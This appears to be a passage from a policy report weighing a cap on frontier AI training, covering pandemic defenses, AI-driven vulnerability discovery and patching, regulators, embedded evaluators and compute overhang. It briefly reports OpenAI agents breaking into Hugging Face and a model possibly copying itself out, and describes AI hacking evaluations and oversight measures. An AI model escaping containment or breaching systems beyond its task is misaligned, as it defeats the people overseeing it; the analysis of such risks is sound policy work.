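| Defense | Cost | Years needed | Two-year cap | Five-year cap | Ten-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
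| DNA screening for US federal grantees | Mostly paid by suppliers | Under 1 | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| DNA screening by over 80% of suppliers | Mostly paid by suppliers | 3 to 4 | Unfinished | Finished | Finished |
| Early detection | Under $100 million a year | About 2 | Borderline | Finished | Finished |
| Respirators for 30 million US workers | $0.5 to $1.5 billion | About 2 | Borderline | Finished | Finished |
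| Far-UVC with convincing trials | No reliable estimate | Perhaps 6 or more | Unfinished | Unfinished | Possible |
| Vaccines within 100 days | About $24 billion | 7 to 10 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Possible |

Five years would be enough for every defense except far-UVC and vaccines. But a government could buy respirators and sequence wastewater without a cap, and it has good reason to, given what open models may already be able to do. The cap adds most for defenses that take longer to prepare than the remaining buffer.

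These dates also come from people who want the work to happen and who assume it will go well. Patel and colleagues explicitly assume that officials will act quickly and the public will cooperate. Most of the estimates are for the United States, and a poorer country that could not afford the same stockpile would remain exposed.

### Whether governments would pay

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet Congress funded only a small part of the $65 billion plan. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, about what *The Four Pillars* would spend on respirators. mRNA vaccines had been the first ready in 2020. If the government put so little into preparing for the next pandemic when people had just lived through one, it might put in even less while a cap was successfully holding the danger back.

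DNA screening has had a similar history. The Trump administration scrapped the previous rules in 2025 and issued the replacement 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order. ChinaTalk reports that biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda until events such as the break-in at Hugging Face made the risks of frontier AI seem less theoretical. A cap that prevented such incidents could also remove the main thing that gets officials to act.

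The record is partly encouraging. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress set aside $5.6 billion in 2004 to buy medical countermeasures over the following ten years. Screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, alongside DNA manufacturers and security experts from both parties. Respirators and early detection are cheap enough that philanthropists could pay for part of them.

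Both cases suggest that governments should commit the money when they adopt the cap, while people are still alarmed. They should probably buy the respirators first, because those would still be in the warehouse if a later Congress lost interest, whereas the airport laboratories would close when their yearly budget ran out.

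## Securing software and critical infrastructure during the delay

Software security needs constant upkeep, unlike a stockpile of respirators, because programs keep changing and people keep finding flaws in old ones. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. It can find a flaw in hours, but a repair takes weeks or months to reach everyone's machines, and the equipment that controls power stations and waterworks stays in service for decades. A pause in AI training would give more time to distribute repairs and replace old equipment, but it would also keep better tools from defenders.

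### From discovery to installation

To remove a flaw that attackers could use, someone has to find it, confirm it is real, write a patch (a corrected piece of the program) and get users to install it.

Finding software flaws has become cheap. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the ten-day search cost about $1.2 million and found 2,300 possible flaws. The system reproduced 1,700 of them and proved in 948 cases that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine.

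Confirming and fixing software flaws takes human labor. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release at the time. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the program's first weeks. Some maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source programs, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it.

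Many users need longer than that. In 2025, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws that attackers were already known to be using. The median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and they fully fixed only 26 percent of them, CyberScoop reports. Organizations had more flaws to fix, but AI was probably not the cause, because Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches. Figures in *Security Point Break* (2026) imply that organizations installed 30 percent more fixes in 2025 than in 2024, but that the share of all the flaws on their machines that they fixed fell from about 17 percent to about 12 percent.

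| Step | Measured time or progress | What a training pause would do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Hours to days | Slow the growth in what anyone can find |
| Confirming it | Far behind discovery | Give reviewers time to clear the backlog |
| Writing a patch | About two weeks for a serious flaw | Give maintainers time to clear the backlog |
| Installing it | Median of 43 days for flaws already in use | Let users catch up before stronger attackers appear |
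| Replacing old equipment | Decades | Help only if the pause is long |

Most users can't install a patch until the companies that package the software have prepared it for them. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a serious flaw that attackers could reach over the internet. Hackaday reports that on 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, were still working on their versions of the fix. A pause would limit how much stronger attackers could become during delays like this one, though it would not have shortened those two weeks.

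### How fast attackers are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. The test also has few hard problems left, since only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

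If the length of the tasks a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 23 percent in the 43 days a typical organization takes to install an urgent patch. It grows almost elevenfold in 491 days, the average in health care according to one American official.

AISI also simulates attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on another system in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that second target as an industrial control system. No one was defending these networks, and the model started with access to them, so a well-run power company should be a harder target.

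A cap on training would not completely stop attackers from improving. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in the network simulations and thinks they would do even better with more. A later version of Mythos Preview also beat the first, though it was not a new model. Under any limit that covers only training, attackers could keep using more computation on each target. MIRI's draft would also allow some further training of existing models.

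### What current models do for defenders

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was an early test of automated defense. In the final, which ended in August 2025, systems built by seven teams had to find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA had planted the flaws in 54 million lines of real software. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43. DARPA reports these results as 86 and 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages match a total of 63 flaws, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA says elsewhere that it planted 70, which would lower the results to 77 and 61 percent. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the software, and patched 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

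Newer AI models find far more software flaws than older ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In Project Glasswing's first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The project later took in about 150 more organizations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

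A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that repairs to open-source software lag far behind the discovery of flaws. By 2 November 2026, the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including some that nobody had reviewed, and maintainers had patched 629.

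The dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). That makes 208 patches in about eight weeks. At this rate, maintainers would need a little over three years to fix the remaining reported flaws and about 27 years to get through the whole list, even if the models found nothing more. The rate should rise, since many of the reports are recent. Many of the flaws are also less serious than the models' ratings suggest. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings.

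*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Garrity's employer, the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger. It also reports that attackers have used just two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that some of this criticism misreads the figures, and that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. There could be many such fixes. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that Microsoft has released more than 5,100 patches in 2026, compared with about 100 a month a year ago, and that the company credits AI for much of the increase.

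### Whether a freeze favors the defenders

If a cap froze AI at its present level, defenders could use today's models to fix the flaws those models can find, leaving fewer for attackers with the same models. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI had already found. This suggests that different searches often find the same flaws. If so, each patch removes a flaw that an attacker would probably have found.

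Nobody knows how much the flaws that defenders find overlap with the ones attackers would find. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's ledger, or 23 percent, and thinks other people are getting to the flaws first. Some of the duplicates may come from changes in how the ledger is kept, since it showed only two in September. If the true overlap were as low as 23 percent, attackers could still find many flaws after defenders had finished.

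A freeze would also keep stronger tools from defenders. A better model might speed up the steps that now delay the work, by confirming flaws more reliably and writing patches that maintainers could accept without much checking. It would probably also find flaws that current models miss, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox. Under a cap, those flaws would remain until they were found by a covert project or by the first strong model after the cap broke down.

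Attackers would keep the models they already have during the delay. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, restricting access to Mythos does little to hold attackers back. Keeping flaws secret until they are fixed may also be getting less effective. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before users have the fix.

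For the first few years, a freeze would probably help defenders more than it hurt them, because current models can already write many of the patches. Anthropic reports that companies used its Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. Open-source repairs were much slower, largely because volunteers had to review reports from outsiders. A stronger model would not obviously give those volunteers more time, or persuade a hospital to shut down a machine for an update. Once people had cleared the backlog, though, the limits of the models would matter more, and every further year of the freeze would hurt defenders more. Open-source maintainers would take at least three years to clear the backlog at their recent pace, according to the dashboard's figures.

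Fixing the most dangerous flaws first could shorten the work, even without a cap. About 95,000 flaws have received official identification numbers in 2026, but only 217 are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Krebs. In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four criteria, including whether attackers can automate the attack and whether the machine is exposed to the internet. At one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws were that urgent and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reports.

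### Rewriting old code

Programmers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Of the 95 entries in one public list of flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, about two thirds are memory errors. (Anthropic chose which programs to search, so the share in other software may be different.)

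Such rewrites can take years by hand, but AI could make them much faster. If a team using AI could rewrite 50,000 lines a day, it could rewrite the 54 million lines in DARPA's challenge in about three years, and ten such teams could do it in under four months.

Testing the new version might take longer than writing it. It has to behave exactly like the old one, even in odd, undocumented cases that other companies' products may depend on. A faithful rewrite would also copy the remaining third of the flaws, such as faulty login checks and weak encryption. Still, if existing models can do much of the work, rewriting software would suit a cap that left those models in use.

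### Power, water, hospitals and banks

Owners of ordinary computers can usually restart them to install a patch, but a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and the maker of an old controller may no longer produce patches. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation enforces them. If controllers last 20 years and companies replace an equal share every year, they would replace a quarter of them during a five-year cap and half during a ten-year cap. Regulators would have to set stricter requirements for new equipment early, or many of the replacements would be as vulnerable as the old controllers.

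Old controllers that stay in service need external safeguards. Companies can disconnect them from the internet, keep spare parts and train staff to run the plant by hand. Because none of this requires a new controller, much of it could be done during a two-year cap.

Water systems use similar equipment but often have less money. The Environmental Protection Agency oversees tens of thousands of them in the United States, and many of the small ones have no security staff. A list of flaws would be of little use to a small utility with nobody to act on it, so governments would probably have to pay for shared teams that visit many sites.

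The Department of Health and Human Services leads on security for American hospitals, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates their medical devices. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to patch their systems, while other sectors take 60 to 90, Jennifer Roberts of the federal health research agency ARPA-H told reporters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. At that average, a hospital could complete one round of patching during a two-year cap and seven during a ten-year cap. If it took 90 days, it could complete eight rounds in two years, so hospitals may gain more from spare machines and extra technicians than from a longer cap.

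Banks are best placed to manage without a pause. In the United States, the Treasury coordinates the sector's security, and banking regulators can examine individual firms. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a project that adapts fixes to the older software versions companies still run. Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java components since June, and its early adopters include JPMorganChase, Visa and Goldman Sachs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

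GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building a national system that uses AI to stop hackers, which may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time held, the tasks AI attackers could handle would become nearly 7,000 times as long over those five years. A five-year extrapolation is unreliable, but it is hard to design a national defense against a threat that is changing anywhere near that fast.

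### Protecting the models themselves

AI companies also have to protect their weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. A cap would make the weights more tempting to steal. If nobody could train a replacement for the best existing models, theft would be the cheapest way for a covert project to get a model that good, and perhaps to take the lead in AI.

A cap would also make model weights easier to guard. Companies would stop adding new frontier models, so they could move the existing ones to a few secure sites, delete spare copies and reduce the number of employees with access. They could also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 116 days. A model's text answers take up little space, so such a limit could still allow normal use. The limit would not stop an insider with physical access,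 so companies would also need guards and background checks.

The same measures would help contain a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so companies also have to plan for attacks from inside their own systems. Anthropic is delaying its next training run partly to make time for this kind of work.

Companies have to secure model weights early, because they cannot get leaked weights back. Security protects only the weights that companies keep secret, however. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and one open release at that level would give attackers such a model without their having to steal it.

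### What a stronger model would undo

If the cap broke down, a disconnected controller would still be hard for attackers to reach, and a program rewritten in Rust would still be free of most memory errors. Guarded buildings and strict access rules would protect the weights of new models as well as old ones. Companies in a renewed race might loosen some of these rules to work faster, but they would not have to build the protections from scratch.

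The results of a search for flaws would be less durable. Individual patches would keep working, but Mozilla could fix every flaw that today's models can find in Firefox and still face hundreds more when a stronger model examined it. Developers also add new code every month, which can introduce more flaws. Software that detects intruders by their current habits could become outdated just as quickly.

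Faster patching would help even against flaws that nobody has found yet. The average number of known flaws open on a company's machines equals the number discovered each day multiplied by the average number of days it takes to fix one. If a company cut its patching time from 43 days to three, and a new model then found flaws at ten times the current rate, the company would still have about 30 percent fewer open than it has today. Its staff would have to install ten times as many patches as they do now, so they would need to automate most of the testing and installation before the cap failed.

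## Building laws, regulators and auditors during the delay

Only a government can force a company to stop a dangerous training run, and it would need both the legal power to do so and officials who can tell when a run is dangerous. American states have recently put AI laws into force within about two years of proposing them, which is fast enough to fit within the delay from most of the caps considered so far. Their officials may need much longer to learn to judge a frontier model.

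### How to tell whether an institution works

A regulator's staff have to judge models with unreliable tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. It quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government could check the staff in the same two ways as alignment research, by testing whether they find flaws that a developer has planted in a model and whether they correctly predict what problems the next model will have.

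Scholefield and colleagues also describe a suggestion by the researcher Righetti. Evaluators would first decide what evidence would clearly persuade policymakers to halt development, such as a randomized trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon, and then work backwards to a practical test. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices came close to this kind of trial, but developers had released stronger models by the time its results appeared, and a regulator needs answers before the next model arrives.

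The power to stop a training run is easier to test. An official could order a company, without warning, to halt a harmless run while an observer times how long the chips keep working. Stopping within a few hours would be good, but a delay of a few weeks would make the power useless against a model that is helping to build its successor. The power should also have survived a court challenge. If the drill continued after the order, it could also test the emergency plan by requiring someone to warn other governments and shut down copies of the model that were already running.

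The best measure of incident reporting is how often regulators hear about an incident from the company before they hear from a victim or a journalist. Since January 2026, California has required companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of the 80 may fall outside the legal definition of a critical safety incident, but comparing the list with OpenAI's reports would show how well the rule works.

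Governments also need rules on who may control very powerful AI, so that no executive, minister or general can secretly direct the strongest models. Auditors could check this if companies kept a tamper-proof log of major instructions. The most convincing evidence that the rules work would be a case in which a court or board refused a head of government or chief executive and the refusal held.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

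Independent auditors pass a similar test if they can publish a damaging finding without losing their access. Until recently, most outside evaluators saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

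On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting this access. The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval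 to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares hosting six independent evaluators to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks because outsiders cannot see the risks as well. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would judge the program by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

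OpenAI took longer and offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

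Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a larger project that places six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

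Some evidence suggests that critical evaluators can keep their access. METR staff helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, published their findings, and then got another project at OpenAI. But the investigators had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Both companies still choose their own evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangements. A law giving auditors a right of entry would remove that weakness.

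### From proposal to working practice

New York has moved quickly since October. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, with the strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2027, they must report critical incidents within 72 hours and give the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

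| Measure | Proposed | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | September 2026 | October 2026 | 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators (limited access) | September 2026 | December 2026 | 12 weeks |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years |
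| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 years |

The EU's high-risk AI rules cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but a change to the law in July 2026 postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. The postponement suggests that legislators can easily put off a duty before it has applied, but it is weak evidence of how fast Europe could regulate a training run.

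Oversight also takes time to start working after a law comes into force. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The yearly audits begin in 2028, so the state will not know until at least 2029 whether companies fix the problems that auditors find.

In the earlier example, the cap lasted 2.2, 5.1 or 8.4 years, depending on the speed of algorithmic progress. If legislators proposed a law on the day the cap began and worked at New York's pace, regulators would have about five months of practice under the shortest cap, 3.3 years under the middle one and 6.6 years under the longest. At the pace of the EU's high-risk rules, no duty would apply until after the two shorter caps had failed. Governments that want experienced regulators by the end of a short cap therefore need to pass most of the laws before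 it starts.

### How a cap could build institutions

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, which is the main reason to expect a cap to help. Under MIRI's draft, each training run that inspectors had to approve would give them practice in checking whether a company is doing what it claims. A regulator could also use the chip records to find out where to send a stop order. Barnett suggests going further, with staff interviews and permanent on-site inspectors modeled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

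A cap would also free people to do this work. If 5 percent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies became inspectors or auditors, governments would gain 250 people who know how developers build frontier models. By comparison, Anthropic's METR team has six people.

In *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times), the diplomacy organizer Nicolas Miailhe wants a slowdown first so that governments have time to build verification, independent assessment and shared incident monitoring. He points to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals but created common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Scientists reported the ozone hole seven weeks later, and governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Though weak, the convention was useful because it already existed when the evidence came. But AI regulators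 have nothing as easy to measure as the ozone hole, so even good institutions might not agree on when to act.

Most of this work does not depend on a cap. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents now, partly to keep a later halt possible. A cap would add the legal powers and the inspectors' practice, since few companies would accept either without it.

### Why the institutions might stay weak

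Political attention may fade once the cap is preventing the incidents that led to it. OpenAI promised employee-like access while the Hugging Face incident was in the news, but announced narrower access two months later. Congress likewise left most of the pandemic plan unfunded after COVID-19. Regulators could partly compensate by publishing reports of near misses, as aviation authorities do, but these reports are unlikely to secure funding.

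Companies would also have money to lobby with, because MIRI's cap would let them keep selling their existing models. *The Closing Window* warns that they could use AI to sway the public, and cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Barnett thinks governments could reverse this kind of influence more easily than a society's dependence on AI. Some companies might prefer to keep the cap, since it would stop newcomers from training rivals to their best models. Those companies would have good reason to lobby for rules that protected them as well as the public.

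Regulators might also become skilled at counting chips but learn little about new models. No new model under MIRI's 10^24 cap could reach New York's 10^26 threshold, or the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. New York counts later training towards its threshold, so modified versions of existing large models would still be covered. But the state's examiners could spend the whole period of the cap reading reports about aging models. If the cap then broke down, the first powerful new model might work quite differently from anything they had examined. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by lowering the reporting thresholds along with the cap, and by having the inspectors who approve each smaller run also test the finished model.

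Legal powers may be too weak as well. New York's largest fine is $3 million, or 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the act's strictest duties. That would hardly deter a company that expected to win a race by breaking the rules.

### The enforcement body's own power

A body strong enough to enforce a cap could become dangerous. It would know where nearly all the large groups of chips are, question researchers about their work and decide who gets an exemption. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council. If they agreed to exempt their own military projects, they could build the strongest models in the world while inspectors enforced the cap on everyone else.

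Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, has raised a similar objection to Amodei's plan for coordination between companies. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he argues that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. An international body would at least include a second country, but most of the world would still have no vote.

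Courts and legislatures could limit the danger, but regulators sometimes need to act within hours. Officials could stop a training run first and defend the order in court afterwards, since stopping a harmless run for a week delays its owner by a week. Exemptions should require public reasons and approval from several independent bodies, because nobody can reliably undo one that produces a dangerous model. Emergency orders should expire unless a legislature renews them. The 30-day limit in MIRI's draft is a start, although renewal would depend on the same two-member council.

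### What would still work after a breakdown

State reporting laws would probably last longest because they do not depend on the treaty. If companies returned to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, New York's duties would apply to the new models without another vote. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states would then still have the knowledge if one state's office lost its staff or funding.

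Independent auditors could survive too. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need a treaty to pay its staff. It does need companies to give it access, and a company in a renewed race would have more to hide and less time to answer questions. Auditors with a legal right of entry would be much harder to shut out than auditors working under a four-month agreement.

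The joint inspectors would leave when the treaty ended, and the chip records would go out of date as factories shipped new chips. If the number of chips doubled every year, half of them would be missing from the records after one year. National regulators could keep updating their own lists, but AI companies would be trying to hire the people who maintain them. Governments could slow the loss of staff with competitive pay and a waiting period before inspectors could join a company they had supervised.

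If the agreement broke down, the legal power to stop a training run would remain in law, but it would be the hardest to use. A government that has just left the agreement to catch up with a rival is unlikely to halt its own leading company, and might instead use the chip records and the lists of researchers to organize a national project. The power would mean much only if an official whom the government could not easily dismiss held it and had used it at least once while the cap was in force.

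## Why a broken cap can leave the world in more danger

Respirators and reporting laws would still protect people after a cap broke down, but the chips and algorithms built up during the delay would speed up a race. If a cap covers only training runs, factories keep making chips for other uses, and researchers keep finding better algorithms that nobody is allowed to apply at scale. AI researchers call this unused stock an overhang, and developers can use all of it at once when the cap breaks.

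### How an overhang builds up

Chips and algorithms multiply each other's effect. In a 2023 framework for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined "effective compute" as physical compute times the efficiency of the software. One FLOP with 2025 software might then equal ten FLOP with 2020 software.

Suppose a cap limits only training runs and lasts five years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027. If that pace continued throughout the cap, capacity would grow 58-fold. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), each unit of computing capacity could do the equivalent of 243 times as much training. When the cap broke, the same share of the world's chips could therefore do the equivalent of about 14,000 times as much training as when the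 cap began.

Without a cap, AI would have become at least as capable by the same date. The danger is that after a cap breaks, developers could make five years of progress in a few training runs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) explains that safety researchers would then have less time with each new level of capability, and society would have less time to get used to it.

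Developers probably couldn't use the whole 14,000 at once. Many of the chips would be busy serving customers, and engineers would have to link chips into clusters large enough for training. Some algorithms that worked in small experiments would fail in large ones.

### Davidson's "dry tinder"

In July 2026 Davidson applied this worry to Plan A, under which governments hold software back from about 2030 but let compute keep growing. His Forethought critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the extra chips to flammable material piling up in a city with a fire at its gates.

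The world would have about 100 times as much AI compute at the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

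All of these inputs are estimates, and the year-long explosion is only Davidson's illustration. The growth in compute comes from a scenario in which it rises fivefold a year until 2033 and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. Davidson used the middle of that later range. The two ends would give speedups of 240 and 1,600 times by 2040.

The fivefold speedup matters most and is the hardest to check, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take if the actual speedup were smaller.

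| Speedup from each tenfold increase in compute | If the deal breaks in 2033 | If the deal breaks in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not produce the result sooner. If such waits made up 5 percent of the original year, the explosion would take at least 18 days, however many chips there were. This seems a strong objection to the one-day figure, but it weakens Davidson's general point less, since governments would struggle to respond in 18 days too.

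Algorithms would accumulate along with the chips. Plan A lets companies research new methods if they publish them, and a body called the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion.

Davidson thinks the overhang would make the deal less stable and its failure worse. If a rival might reach superintelligence within a week of cheating, a government that suspects cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.

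### Why the starting risk matters

Someone who already thinks disaster is nearly certain has little more to fear from a faster explosion. If the chance of extinction is 99 percent without a deal, a breakdown can add at most one percentage point. Even if a breakdown made extinction certain, a deal with an even chance of breaking would be worth trying by the break-even test, as long as an orderly exit brought the risk below 98 percent.

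Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has much more to lose from a broken deal. Suppose an orderly exit would lower the risk to 2 percent, and the deal again has an even chance of breaking. The deal then increases the overall risk if the risk after a breakdown is above 18 percent. Davidson describes a plausible way for this to happen. The risk might be only 10 percent because a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion altogether. Ten years of building chips would remove the shortage and allow a disaster that would otherwise not have happened.

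People with different views of the risk can therefore agree on every figure in Davidson's calculation and still disagree about Plan A. To support it, a pessimist mainly needs the deal to have some chance of working, while an optimist also needs good reason to believe that the world would survive its failure.

### Putting the chips where a rival can destroy them

Plan A acknowledges the problem but still favors having the extra chips, because more compute would let developers use readable designs despite their lower efficiency. Chips are also easier to guard than algorithms, which covert projects could steal or read about. Discussing its plan, the AI Futures Project says it is better for progress to come mostly from compute, provided the agreement is reversible.

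Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to make the deal reversible. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centers in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centers.

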